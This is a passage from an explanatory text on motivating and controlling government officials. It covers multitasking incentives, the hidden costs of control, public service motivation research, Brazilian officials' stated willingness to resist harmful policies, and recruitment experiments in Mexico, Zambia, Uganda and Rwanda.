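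One might hope that a conscientious official would resist this pressure. Let *x* be her effort on speed and *y* her effort on accuracy, with *x* + *y* = 1 because she is already working at full capacity. Each unit of either is worth *m* to her, and speed also earns her a bonus of *b* per unit. Each task becomes more tiresome the more of it she does, which costs her *x*²/2 and *y*²/2. She does best when a little more of either task would bring her the same, so *b* + *m* − *x* = *m* − *y*, or

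*x* − *y* = *b*

Without a bonus, she divides her effort equally. With a bonus of 0.4, she puts 0.7 into speed and 0.3 into accuracy. Her motivation, *m*, cancels out of the equation, so caring more about the job as a whole wouldn't protect her accuracy. For that, she would have to care more about accuracy than about speed.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure an important part of a job may do better to pay a flat salary, even if the rest would be easy to reward. This advice assumes that the employee will do some work without a reward. They also suggested giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the others to someone else. For example, a welfare office could set targets for the clerks who register claims but not for the caseworkers who decide those claims.

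Tasks don't always compete in this way. Seva Mandir's teachers had to be at school to teach, so paying them for attendance didn't draw effort away from the children.

### When control makes people less willing

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested for crowding out in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent chose how much to do for a principal at her own expense, after the principal had either imposed a minimum or left her free. On average, agents did less under a minimum than when left free, which Falk and Kosfeld attributed to the agents feeling mistrusted. A selfish agent would have done nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

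Control has two opposite effects on the average, as another invented example shows. Of ten agents, seven would freely give 30 and three would give nothing, so the average is 21. A minimum of 10 makes the three selfish agents give 10 each, but the other seven take offence and cut their gifts to 20, so the average falls to 17. If only three of the ten were generous, the same minimum would raise the average from 9 to 13. A minimum of 25 would raise the average in either group, even if every agent gave only the minimum. In these cases, control lowers the average only when the minimum is low and most agents are generous.

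Later experimenters found the effect again, but it seems smaller and less regular than the original suggested. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), and classes its outcome as mixed. They repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum.

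How a principal imposes control also matters. In one later experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound the principal as well as the agent. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a game in which principal and agent gained from the same choices. Control still had a hidden cost, but a smaller one when it came through impersonal rules. If this holds in a welfare office, a random audit of every caseworker should cause less resentment than a supervisor's decision to watch one of them.

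Wiederhold and Riener (2016) studied whether people who had worked together reacted differently to control. Some subjects first played a game that required coordinating with others, while the rest did a task alone. Those who had played the game later put in more effort as agents, whether or not the principal controlled them. But control also reduced their effort more, especially if they had coordinated successfully. Wiederhold and Riener suggest that these agents may have seen the control as excessive. Close supervision may therefore reduce effort more in an office with good working relationships, though that office may still outperform one without them.

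These experiments differ from government work. They last an hour or two, and the agent faces a restriction on her choices rather than an inspection that might catch her. In the call-centre experiment, callers cheated more when the company stopped reporting bad pledges, so the checks prevented more cheating than any resentment of them provoked. Crowding out occurs in the laboratory, but this experiment and the camera trial suggest that a well-enforced control can outweigh it, at least on tasks that are simple to check.

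### Autonomy and results in Nigeria and Ghana

The best-known evidence that control goes with worse results in government comes from Nigeria. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) compared survey data on management practices in the organisations responsible for 4,700 public projects with independent engineers' assessments of the projects' progress. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those with more incentives and monitoring completed fewer.

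A 2013 draft of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* estimated that project completion was 18 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in autonomy. That is roughly the step from an average organisation to one that gives more autonomy than five in six organisations. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana.

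The engineers' assessments are better evidence than the self-ratings in Langbein's survey, because an official can exaggerate on a questionnaire more easily than she can mislead an engineer about whether a clinic is finished.

The comparison between organisations is weaker. The Nigerian projects belonged to only 63 organisations, whose management practices were not randomly assigned. A ministry with many unfinished roads may attract more monitoring because of them, and one that finishes its roads may earn more freedom. Either would produce the same pattern even if monitoring helped, as in the audited office with the reluctant clerks. A similar comparison in Ghana found the same pattern but has the same problem.

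The index also combines monitoring with incentives, so we can't tell which of them is associated with unfinished projects, or why. Nigerian officials may have spent time on reports instead of their projects, lost interest in the projects, or waited for permission to fix problems they could already see.

In its summary of the Nigerian study, the research centre IGC (2014) adds that autonomy helped most in organisations where more officials reported seeing corruption, the reverse of what most people would expect. One possible explanation is that superiors in these organisations were corrupt themselves, so each extra approval gave them another chance to ask for a bribe. But officials may also report corruption more readily where they feel safe doing so, in which case their reports are a poor measure of how much corruption there was.

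### Random inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives a better idea of what discretion is worth. The state's pollution regulator can choose which factories to inspect, and an official who knows the local plants may have a good idea of which ones are dirty. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants in a sample of 960, and required it to assign the extra visits at random.

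The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more. According to the 2014 draft, they were more than twice as likely as other plants to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator kept its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to reach. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated that, as a result, the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. Doubling the number of inspections therefore left the expected penalty about the same.

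When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting.

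These two findings are compatible because discretion can beat chance without being very accurate. If five plants in a hundred are extreme polluters, a random visit reaches one 5 per cent of the time. An official who picks one 15 per cent of the time is usually wrong, but she still finds them three times as often as random visits would.

The experiment added random visits and left the regulator's discretionary ones in place, so it shows that a rule can waste inspectors' time, not that control made pollution worse. The threefold difference comes from a simulation. Where factories bribe inspectors, random visits could have an advantage that this comparison would miss. Better measurement of emissions would help in either case. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that it would reduce pollution, so their results favour better monitoring of plants over more frequent visits.

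### Honig's case for support, and the reply

Dan Honig, a scholar of public management, argues in *Mission Driven Bureaucrats* (2024) that governments rely too much on compliance. Many officials already want to serve the public, he thinks, and others would come to want it under better managers. Much of their work is also hard to verify, so targets and reporting rules can secure only the visible part. Managing through such rules wears down committed officials and encourages them to leave. Honig would rather have managers let staff use their judgement, help them get better at the work, and keep them in touch with its purpose and with colleagues who share it. He accepts that compliance suits some jobs, particularly those where a superior can easily observe what matters.

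But discretion also gives room to the idle and the corrupt. In Langbein's survey, employees who preferred their pay to their work used discretion to produce less. A purchasing officer whom nobody checks can take a kickback as easily as find a bargain, and her manager often can't tell in advance which she will do. Honig's advice could also fail gradually if an agency known for leaving its staff alone starts to attract people who don't want to be supervised.

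Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested both sides of this dispute in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021). They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, whose procurement officers buy everyday supplies for public offices. An auditor had to approve each payment to a supplier. The researchers randomly assigned officers to receive more autonomy from the auditors, a bonus for getting good value, both, or neither.

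Autonomy lowered the prices officers paid without lowering the quality of the goods. If most officers had been waiting for a chance to steal, prices should have risen. Prices fell more under auditors who tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus did little on average, but it lowered prices under auditors who approved purchases promptly.

The auditors' behaviour matters because they are agents too. An auditor has no obvious reason to care if a school gets its paper late or pays too much for it, and he may demand extra documents to protect himself or extract a bribe. Suppose the best available price for a purchase is 100, but an officer with autonomy pays 105 because of carelessness or a kickback. Prior approval cuts that excess from 5 to 2, but a slow auditor adds 6 because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money. The government then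 pays 108. With a prompt auditor who adds only 1, it pays 103, which is less than it would pay if the officer had autonomy.

The result supports Honig's practical advice where the people exercising control do it badly. It gives weaker support to his view of what officials want, because an officer with no interest in public service might also buy more cheaply once her suppliers could count on prompt payment. Some officers responded to a bonus, which suggests that they hadn't been getting the best price they could, although better prices take effort and even a conscientious officer has other things to do.

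These officers also never worked without oversight. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that the pre-approval system probably does more harm than good, but recommends rigorous audits after purchase. Auditors can check stationery purchases by comparing price and quality across offices. It would be much harder to audit a social worker's decision to give a family another chance, and Honig's argument matters most for that sort of work.

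### Which tasks and which staff

Control is most useful when a superior can easily check the result and the staff wouldn't otherwise produce it. It is most likely to do harm when the superior can check only part of the work and the staff already want to do all of it. The table shows the four combinations of result visibility and staff motivation. It draws on studies of very different jobs and countries because none of these experiments varied both.

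| | Most staff want to do the job well | Most staff don't |
|---|---|---|
| **A superior can check the result** | Leave them free to choose the method and check afterwards | Control helps most, if someone enforces it |
| **He can check only part of the work** | Control is most likely to do harm | Control secures the visible part and little else |

The camera trial is the clearest case of control that helps. Punjab's purchasing belongs in the same row of the table, but its column is unclear because the experiment didn't measure what the officers cared about. The purchasing results also depended on the auditors, who aren't in the table. A slow or corrupt auditor can make control harmful even where the result is easy to check.

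The claim that closer control does harm in the lower left of the table is plausible but less well supported. It rests on multitasking theory, on laboratory experiments in which the effect is often small, and on surveys and comparisons between organisations in which control may be a response to poor performance.

The nurses in Udaipur, who responded to the time clocks by reporting more village visits, are a fair example of the lower right. Leaving them unmonitored wasn't a solution either, since their health posts were often closed before the clocks were introduced.

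Most offices contain both people who care about the work and people who don't, and the caseworker's supervisor may not know who is who. If he redoes a few randomly chosen files after the decisions, he gives his staff no target to chase and leaves them free to decide how to investigate. But so few checks, with such light penalties, won't do much to change the behaviour of those who don't care.

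## Public service motivation and what it predicts

The caseworker's supervisor could make better use of his few checks if he knew which of his staff cared about the work. Researchers in public administration call this disposition public service motivation, or PSM, and have tried to measure it with questionnaires.

Perry and Wise introduced public service motivation (PSM) in a 1990 essay, *The Motivational Bases of Public Service*, after American politicians had spent more than a decade criticising the civil service and trying to reform it. They defined PSM as "an individual's predisposition to respond to motives grounded primarily or uniquely in public institutions". Some of these motives are rational, such as the appeal of helping to make policy. Others come from a sense of duty to society or from feelings such as compassion. Perry and Wise predicted that officials with more PSM would perform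 better, feel more committed to their organisations and be keener to stay.

Later researchers tied public service motivation less closely to public institutions, partly because people can serve the public elsewhere. In *Measurement and Public Service Motivation*, Lewis asks what the original definition means if the graduates with the most public service motivation now look for work in charities.

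### What the questionnaire asks

In 1996 Perry published a questionnaire with four parts. People rate how much they agree with statements, and researchers combine the answers into a score. In 2013 Kim and colleagues changed two of the parts and published a version with 16 statements for use in many countries. The table paraphrases one statement from each part.

| Part of Perry's questionnaire | Part of the 2013 version | A statement, paraphrased |
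|---|---|---|
| Attraction to policy-making | Attraction to public service | Politics is a dirty word (1996; disagreeing raises the score) |
| Commitment to the public interest | Commitment to public values | People should be able to count on public services without interruption (2013) |
| Compassion | Compassion | Seeing others treated unfairly upsets me a lot (2013) |
| Self-sacrifice | Self-sacrifice | I care more about making a difference to society than about my own achievements (1996) |

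The change in the first row is larger than it looks, because Perry's statements were about liking politics, while the 2013 statements are about helping the community and finding public service meaningful. A caseworker who hates politics but loves her job would score low on Perry's statements and high on the 2013 ones.

PSM is narrower than intrinsic motivation. If our caseworker likes the detective work in a doubtful file, and would enjoy investigating insurance claims just as much, she has intrinsic motivation but not PSM. A colleague who finds the files dreary but still checks them carefully because poor families depend on the benefit is showing PSM. Vogel and Homberg (2021), in *P-Hacking, P-Curves, and the PSM–Performance Relationship*, describe PSM as an internalised motive, meaning that people have made a set of values part of who they are.

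Officials with equally high PSM scores may also support different policies. One caseworker may think strict checks protect money meant for the poor, while another may think they humiliate claimants.

Perry's questionnaire overlaps with political ideology. Lewis points out that it asks people to weigh social equity against concerns such as liberty, and to say how important they think social programmes are. Americans who score high on these questions would usually count as liberals. Perry found no correlation between ideology and the total score in 1997, but only because conservatives scored higher on attraction to policy-making and liberals scored higher on self-sacrifice, and these differences offset each other. People who scored high on one of these parts tended to score lower on the other, which makes it doubtful that the two parts measure a single motive.

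A liberal in a welfare agency may score high on PSM and also think highly of the agency's work simply because she agrees with what it does. Research on performance often can't account for this, because many of the surveys are run by governments, which can't ask their staff about politics.

### How strong the link with performance is

*The Antecedents and Outcomes of Public Service Motivation* (2024), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 177 studies and put the correlation between public service motivation (PSM) and job performance at 0.51. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so PSM statistically accounts for about 26 per cent of the variance in performance between people.

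Public service motivation had a correlation of 0.43 with performance of the tasks in the job description, which is closer to what a supervisor means by diligence. That accounts for 18 per cent of the variance. The correlation was higher, at 0.55, for things the job doesn't strictly require, such as helping colleagues.

A correlation of 0.43 is large by the standards of social science, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to leave unsupervised. If PSM and task performance both follow a bell curve, about 64 of every 100 officials with above-average PSM will also be above average at their assigned tasks, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. If a supervisor stopped checking all 100, about 36 below-average performers would go unchecked.

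The pooled figures also include an upward correction for measurement error. If the PSM and performance scores each have a reliability of 0.8, for example, an observed correlation of 0.41 becomes 0.51. The correction is reasonable for estimating how closely the motive itself is related to performance. But a supervisor has only the imprecise questionnaire score, which in this example explains 17 per cent of the variance in performance rather than the 26 per cent implied by the corrected correlation.

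Results also differ greatly between countries. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between public service motivation and performance was 0.59 in countries classed as collectivist and 0.34 in those classed as individualist, accounting for 35 and 12 per cent of the variance. Public service motivation may fit better with the values of collectivist societies and so have more effect there. The difference may also arise because people in different countries answer questionnaires differently.

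An earlier meta-analysis, *The Benefits of PSM* by Sahar, Bel and Esteve, found more mixed results. Of its 76 estimates of the relationship between PSM and individual performance, 39 were positive and statistically significant, 31 were not significant, and 6 were significantly negative. It still concluded that there is a genuine positive effect. The two meta-analyses may differ partly because the earlier one used regression estimates, which usually allow for other differences between officials, while the 2024 one pooled simple correlations. The earlier one also included unpublished work, which the later one left out.

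Journals prefer significant results, so published studies can suggest a relationship that doesn't exist. Vogel and Homberg checked for this by looking at the published p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no relationship. When no relationship exists, a significant result is as likely to have a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 as one below 0.01. A real relationship produces many more p-values below 0.01. Vogel and Homberg concluded that selective reporting can't fully explain the link between PSM and performance.

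However, their test doesn't identify what produces the link. If officials who flatter themselves on one questionnaire also do so on the next, the two sets of answers will be correlated and the p-values will be very small.

### Self-ratings and other measures

Early studies relied on officials' own ratings of their performance. Most people want to seem public-spirited and hard-working, and some try harder than others to seem so. Suppose PSM and performance are unrelated, but this tendency accounts for half of the variation in the answers about each. The correlation between the two sets of answers would then be 0.5, about the same as the pooled figure. Nobody knows whether the tendency is that strong, but the correlation alone can't rule it out.

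As in Brehm and Gates's surveys, happiness at work could also increase both scores even if nobody exaggerates. Lewis raises this problem for research on PSM.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by measuring performance without self-ratings. Andersen, Heinesen and Pedersen (2014) found a link between Danish teachers' PSM and their pupils' grades, which Sahar and colleagues consider stronger evidence than self-ratings. Teachers can't raise their pupils' grades by describing themselves as compassionate. The direction of cause is still uncertain, because teaching a class that does well may keep a teacher motivated.

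Other evidence is mixed. In 2001, Alonso and Lewis (a different Lewis) tested the link between PSM and performance in two large datasets, each with two measures of performance, and only some of their estimates supported it. In the Punjab clinics, doctors who scored higher on questionnaires covering PSM and personality came to work more often, but inspectors could see whether they were there. The 2024 meta-analysis doesn't report separate correlations for self-rated and independently measured performance, so its figure of 0.51 may well be too high for the latter.

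Lewis suggests comparing whole agencies on a task with a clear right answer, such as economic forecasting. This would also test whether agencies with motivated staff perform well as a whole. A welfare office with devoted caseworkers can still perform badly if its rules send files to the wrong people.

### Raising motivation in an experiment

An experiment can help establish the direction of causation. If a researcher raises motivation in a randomly chosen group and its output goes up, a good experience of the job can't be the reason. Vogel and Homberg count Bellé's 2013 experiment with Italian nurses as support for the claim that PSM improves performance.

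In these experiments, reminding people whom their work helps may change how much good they think the particular task does, without making them care more about the public in general. Extra effort over one afternoon is also weak evidence of how someone will work in their tenth year on the job.

The effect of PSM may also depend on the people around an official. Sahar and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Esteve and others in which PSM affected donations of money more when other people were also acting for the group's benefit. If that carries over to offices, the same PSM score will predict less in a workplace where nobody else makes an effort.

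### Guerrilla bureaucracy in Brazil

Most of this research treats PSM as desirable in government staff. In *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) asked what officials with high PSM would do if the government wanted something harmful. They borrowed "guerrilla government", Rosemary O'Leary's term for officials who work against their superiors' wishes.

Schuster and colleagues surveyed federal officials in Brazil between July and September 2017. They chose this period because they thought few people would dispute that the president, Michel Temer, was "unprincipled", meaning that he had little commitment to the public interest. Temer had taken office after the impeachment of Dilma Rousseff, which many observers considered undemocratic. A recording had recently emerged in which he appeared to endorse bribery, and his approval rating was 3 per cent in one poll.

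The survey asked officials how often, from never to always, they would react in various ways if management insisted on a policy they were convinced was against the public interest and could significantly harm society. About 1,700 people answered all the questions on public service motivation and sabotage.

| Reaction | Would do it often or always |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64% |
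| Privately try to persuade colleagues not to carry it out | 38% |
| Quit rather than carry it out | 34% |
| Privately inform the media or outside groups of the harm | 30% |
| Privately disobey | 25% |
| Privately undermine the policy inside the agency | 24% |

(All the questions used the same frequency scale, although it suits quitting poorly.) Only 7.5 per cent said they would rarely or never do any of these things.

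Officials with higher public service motivation (PSM) were more willing to object, quit and sabotage. On a five-point scale of how often they would do each, one extra point of PSM was associated with an increase of 0.7 for objecting and 0.5 for quitting, but only 0.2 for sabotage. Most officials would therefore object first, and PSM predicts objecting much better than it predicts sabotage. An official who objects openly and then follows the instruction has still complied.

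Attraction to public service was the part of the questionnaire most strongly associated with sabotage. It covers finding public service meaningful and contributing to the common good, which is roughly what a government agency would look for in recruits.

Officials who said that their work was closely supervised, or that the government could easily dismiss them, were also less willing to sabotage a policy, but no less willing to object to it. An earlier American study had found that the threat of retribution made no significant difference to officials' willingness to rebel. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Brazilian officials may fear dismissal more because they have fewer good alternatives in the private sector, which means a larger *L* in Shapiro and Stiglitz's terms.

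The officials were answering a hypothetical question, and it is easier to say that one would leak a document than to leak it. The same people reported their PSM and their willingness to resist, so the problem with self-ratings applies here too, though it is somewhat less serious because being willing to sabotage doesn't obviously make a good impression. Only 15 per cent of the officials invited replied to the survey, so the percentages in the table are a rough guide to Brazilian officials in general.

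The survey also can't show that Temer's presidency caused any of the answers. The question didn't mention him or any real policy, and nobody asked the same officials under a more popular president. More importantly, the officials had to assume they were already convinced that the policy was harmful, so the survey doesn't show how easily officials with high PSM become convinced of that, or how often they are right.

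### Serving the public and obeying the government

Wanting to serve the public therefore makes an official more willing to carry out a policy if she thinks it does the public some good, and less willing if she thinks it does harm.

A small change to the shirking condition makes this clearer. Let *s* be the strength of an official's PSM, and let *v* be how much good she thinks a policy does, from −1 for great harm to +1 for great benefit. Her own motivation to carry it out is *s* × *v*, so she complies if

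*p* × *L* + *s* × *v* ≥ *c*

In an invented example, the work takes an official 3 units of effort. The table shows the smallest expected penalty, *p* × *L*, that will make her do it.

| Official | Policy she thinks does good (*v* = 0.5) | Policy she thinks does harm (*v* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong PSM (*s* = 8) | 0 | 7 |
| Weak PSM (*s* = 2) | 2 | 4 |

The official with strong public service motivation (PSM) needs no supervision to carry out a policy she approves of, while her colleague needs some. If they both think a policy is harmful, it takes almost twice the penalty to make her carry it out as it does to make him. A government with an expected penalty of 4 could get him to carry out either policy, but could get her to carry out only the one she approves of. PSM therefore reduces the need for supervision only while officials think well of the government's policies.

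The sign of *v* depends on the official's judgement, which may be wrong. Lewis asks whether public-spirited foresters would obey a president who ordered them to cut down the nation's forests, and whether refusing would count as good performance. Many people would support the foresters, but an official can be just as convinced that a lawful and popular policy is harmful. Schuster and colleagues accept that sabotaging an elected government in such a case may undermine democracy. Finer had this worry about Friedrich's conscientious experts, and it applies even to officials with high PSM scores.

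A supervisor who inspires his staff can make them more likely to resist later. In the Brazilian survey, officials whose superiors generated enthusiasm for the organisation's mission tended to have higher public service motivation (PSM), which was in turn associated with greater willingness to resist. If the enthusiasm did raise their PSM, it also made them less willing to serve a purpose they thought wrong.

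The resistance may not last, because the officials most willing to object are also more willing to leave. In both meta-analyses PSM had no clear relationship with wanting to quit, which makes sense if it keeps people in jobs where they feel useful and drives them out of jobs where they feel complicit. Among the Brazilian officials who said they would quit over a harmful policy, 79 per cent would also try to talk management out of it, compared with 56 per cent of the rest. Those who would quit were also almost four times as willing as the rest to engage in sabotage. If they all left, the share of staff willing to object would fall from 64 to 56 per cent.

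## Recruiting people who already have the motive

An agency can try to hire people who already want to do the job well. It can't observe motivation directly, but its job offer influences who applies. Pay, promotion prospects and the stated purpose of the work each appeal to different people, so an offer that attracts more capable applicants may also attract less dedicated ones.

### How an offer sorts people

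Let *w* be the pay, *m* the value someone puts on doing the job apart from pay, and *u* what she could earn elsewhere. She applies if

*w* + *m* ≥ *u*

More able people usually have better offers, so their *u* is higher. Suppose the possible applicants for a caseworker's job fall into six groups of equal size, and their ability is unrelated to their dedication.

| Pay elsewhere (*u*) | Value put on the work (*m*) | Applies at a salary of 100 | Applies at a salary of 120 |
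|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 115 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 115 | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 140 | 0 | No | No |
| 140 | 30 | No | Yes |

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) uses a formal model to show that higher pay attracts abler applicants but lowers the share who are dedicated. For example, raising a salary from 100 to 120 might increase applicants' average pay elsewhere from 98 to 110 and reduce the dedicated share from 67 to 60 per cent. The ablest applicants are dedicated at either salary, because people with such good offers elsewhere would not otherwise apply. Raising pay therefore reduces dedication among recruits if an office picks applicants at random, but not if it hires only the ablest.

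*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) uses a similar model to show that the outcome changes if abler people also tend to be more public-spirited. Suppose three groups of people could earn 90, 115 and 140 elsewhere and value the work itself at 0, 10 and 25. At a salary of 100 only the first group applies, and at 120 all three do, so higher pay raises both the average ability and the average dedication of applicants.

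### Three recruitment drives

Dal Bó and colleagues tested this in 2011, when the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. The government advertised the jobs in 106 towns. When people phoned to register, those from 65 randomly chosen towns were told the job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about 500 dollars), and those from the other 41 were told it paid 3,750. Applicants then took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation.

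The higher wage attracted people who had earned more in their last job, about 4,300 pesos a month compared with 3,480. They also solved half a puzzle more on a 12-item intelligence test. Their scores on Perry's public service motivation questionnaire were slightly higher, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. But they were no more likely to have volunteered in the past year, and about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work. The results are reasonable evidence that the higher wage did not greatly reduce dedication among applicants, but weak evidence that it increased it.

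Higher pay also helped to fill the posts. Among the people the government selected, 43 per cent accepted the job at the lower wage and 58 per cent at the higher one. Those with higher PSM scores were no more likely to accept. Dal Bó and colleagues measured who applied and who accepted, but not how well the recruits worked.

An experiment in Zambia followed recruits into the job. In 2010 the government was creating a civil-service post for health workers in remote villages, where charities had relied on informal helpers, often volunteers. Officials worried that people who saw themselves as civil servants would care less about their neighbours. The recruitment posters stressed the chance to become a nurse or a clinical officer in 24 of 48 districts, chosen at random, and service to the community in the other 24.

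The career posters attracted applicants with better school exam results. These applicants averaged 2.34 on a measure of dedication, compared with 2.51 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The measure combined applicants' plans to stay in the community with how far they saw its interests as their own. Local panels then chose two people for each village, giving most weight to exam results. The people they hired averaged 2.55 for dedication in both halves of the country, as the model predicts when an employer picks the most able applicants.

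All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should come from who they were rather than what they stood to gain. To check this, Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the benefits of the job. On arrival, those who had seen the career posters put 38 per cent more beans on career prospects than the others, but after the training there was no clear difference.

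Over the next 18 months, the career-poster recruits averaged about 413 household visits each, compared with 319 for the others. The workers reported these visits themselves, but clinic records and a household survey broadly agreed with their reports. Births at health centres rose by 30 per cent relative to the other districts. About 16 per cent of young children were underweight, compared with 21 per cent in the other districts, though this result is on the edge of statistical significance. Both groups said they worked similar hours, so the career-poster recruits seem to have done more per hour.

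In Uganda, higher expected earnings had a worse effect. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, recruited village health promoters. Promoters visit households and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC pays them no salary, but they keep a profit on the soap, oil and other goods they sell. Recruiters truthfully told women in some villages the maximum that promoters earned, 200,000 shillings a month (about 59 dollars), in others the average of 30,000, and in others the minimum of 7,000.

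In a separate experiment, about 6,800 women gave their views of the job. Of those who heard the minimum pay, 40 per cent thought promoters did the job mainly to earn money, compared with 47 per cent of those who heard the maximum. The women knew little about the job or about BRAC, so they seem to have inferred the job's purpose from the pay.

This affected who applied. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, vacancies attracted about three applicants each when the advertised figure was high and two when it was low. But an earlier version of the study, *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno 2015), reports that women who had volunteered in health care were 36 per cent less likely to apply when they heard the maximum rather than the minimum. The promoters whom BRAC hired after advertising the maximum also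 gave 55 per cent less to a health charity when they could donate in private.

Over two years, 27 per cent of the promoters quit, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher among those who had heard the maximum earnings than among those who had heard the minimum. Some of this gap was probably due to disappointment, because promoters' real earnings didn't depend on what the recruiter had told them. When Deserranno allowed for differences in dedication, the effect of the advertised earnings on quitting shrank by 40 per cent, so the type of person hired seems to explain a good part of it. More dedicated promoters also visited more households and carried out more checks on mothers. BRAC has since changed its recruitment guidelines to emphasise volunteering more and earnings less.

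### Why the answers differ

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the offer varied | Salary | Career or community | Expected earnings from sales |
| Ability of applicants | Higher | Higher | Education about the same |
| Dedication of applicants | About the same or slightly higher | Perhaps lower | Lower |
| Dedication of those hired | Not compared | The same | Lower |
| Work after hiring | Not measured | Better | Worse |

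One likely reason for the difference is that people inferred from the offer what the job involved. A promoter must sell a lot of soap to earn 200,000 shillings, so a woman who wants to help sick neighbours may reasonably think the job is not for her. A development agent's government salary of 5,000 pesos doesn't suggest that she spends her day selling. The Zambian career posters named doctors and nurses as people a recruit might work with or become, and someone can want to be a nurse to help people.

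The range of ability among applicants also matters. Higher pay can improve a workforce by attracting people who have better offers elsewhere, but there may have been few such people in the Ugandan villages. Deserranno suggests that the women differed too little in education and income for this to happen. BRAC could also recruit only members of its own microfinance groups. If higher pay attracts few abler people, it makes the workforce less dedicated with little gain in ability.

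The Zambian panels also had more choice. They interviewed almost five people for each post, while BRAC had two or three applicants for each vacancy. BRAC looked for women who cared about the community, but it could choose only from those who applied.

Changing the offer may also do very little. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, reports a later experiment in Sierra Leone in which community monitoring and financial incentives improved services, but an attempt to improve recruitment had little effect. Other agencies therefore cannot safely expect gains as large as those in Zambia. The Zambian gains may also have depended on a promise that few recruits could use. By 2019, only 5 of the 307 original health workers had applied to train for a higher post, and 3 had won a place.

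### Who applies and how hard they work

A performance contract can improve results by attracting better people or by making the same people work harder. If results improve after a ministry introduces one, the ministry can't tell which effect caused the improvement. The Zambian design isolated the first effect by giving all recruits the same prospects, so it couldn't measure the second.

Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, measured how performance pay affected both recruitment and effort among primary-school teachers in Rwanda. They first randomly chose which labour markets would advertise teaching posts with performance pay and which with a fixed wage. After the new teachers had started, they randomly chose which schools would actually use performance pay. Some applicants for each type of contract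 therefore worked under the other.

The table shows how this works, using invented gains in pupils' test scores.

| | Works for a fixed wage | Works under a performance contract |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a fixed wage | 10 | 14 |
| Applied for a performance contract | 11 | 15 |

Recruitment adds 1 point, which is the difference down a column, where the contract is the same but the applicants differ. Extra effort adds 4 points, which is the difference across a row, where the kind of recruit is the same but the contract differs. In an ordinary reform, we would see only the 10 and the 15.

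In Rwanda, too, most of the improvement in pupils' learning came from teachers' effort. Teachers who had applied for performance pay seemed less generous to pupils in an experimental game, but they taught at least as well as the others. This suggests that less dedicated applicants aren't always a problem, at least when the employer can measure and reward results. A welfare office that can't easily tell whether a decision was right has more reason to worry.

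A drawback of the second randomisation is that some teachers worked under a contract they hadn't applied for. The surprise itself could make them work less if it was unwelcome, or more if it was welcome. The Zambian and Ugandan experiments have the same problem, since some recruits there also found that the job differed from the advertisement.

### Honest and corrupt recruits

Dedication to the public usually includes honesty, which is hard to measure by asking people, so economists often use a dice task. A student rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for a higher number. Nobody can tell whether she lied about any one roll.

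Repeating the task shows how much people cheat. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, so an honest student who rolls 40 times should report a total of about 140. About 95% of honest students would report between 119 and 161. A student who reports 180 has almost certainly lied, but one who reports 155 may just have been lucky. The task is much better for comparing groups, because the average total of 100 honest students would almost always be within 3 points of 140.

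In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang gave a task of this kind to students in India. Those who appeared to cheat more were more likely to want a government job. Government nurses who appeared to cheat on the task were also more often fraudulently absent from work, which is evidence that lying about dice is related to behaviour in office.

Barfort and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the reverse in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. More honest students there were more likely to want public jobs. Dishonest students cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where they could earn more.

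Both results make sense if people choose jobs partly by what they expect the workplace to be like. Suppose a government job pays 100 and a private one 110. An honest person values public service at 20, but loses 3 of that for every 10% of her colleagues who are corrupt. A dishonest person doesn't value service, but can make 3 in bribes for every 10% of his colleagues who are corrupt, because they help him and cover for him.

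| Share of officials who are corrupt | Value of the job to an honest person | Value of the job to a dishonest person | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
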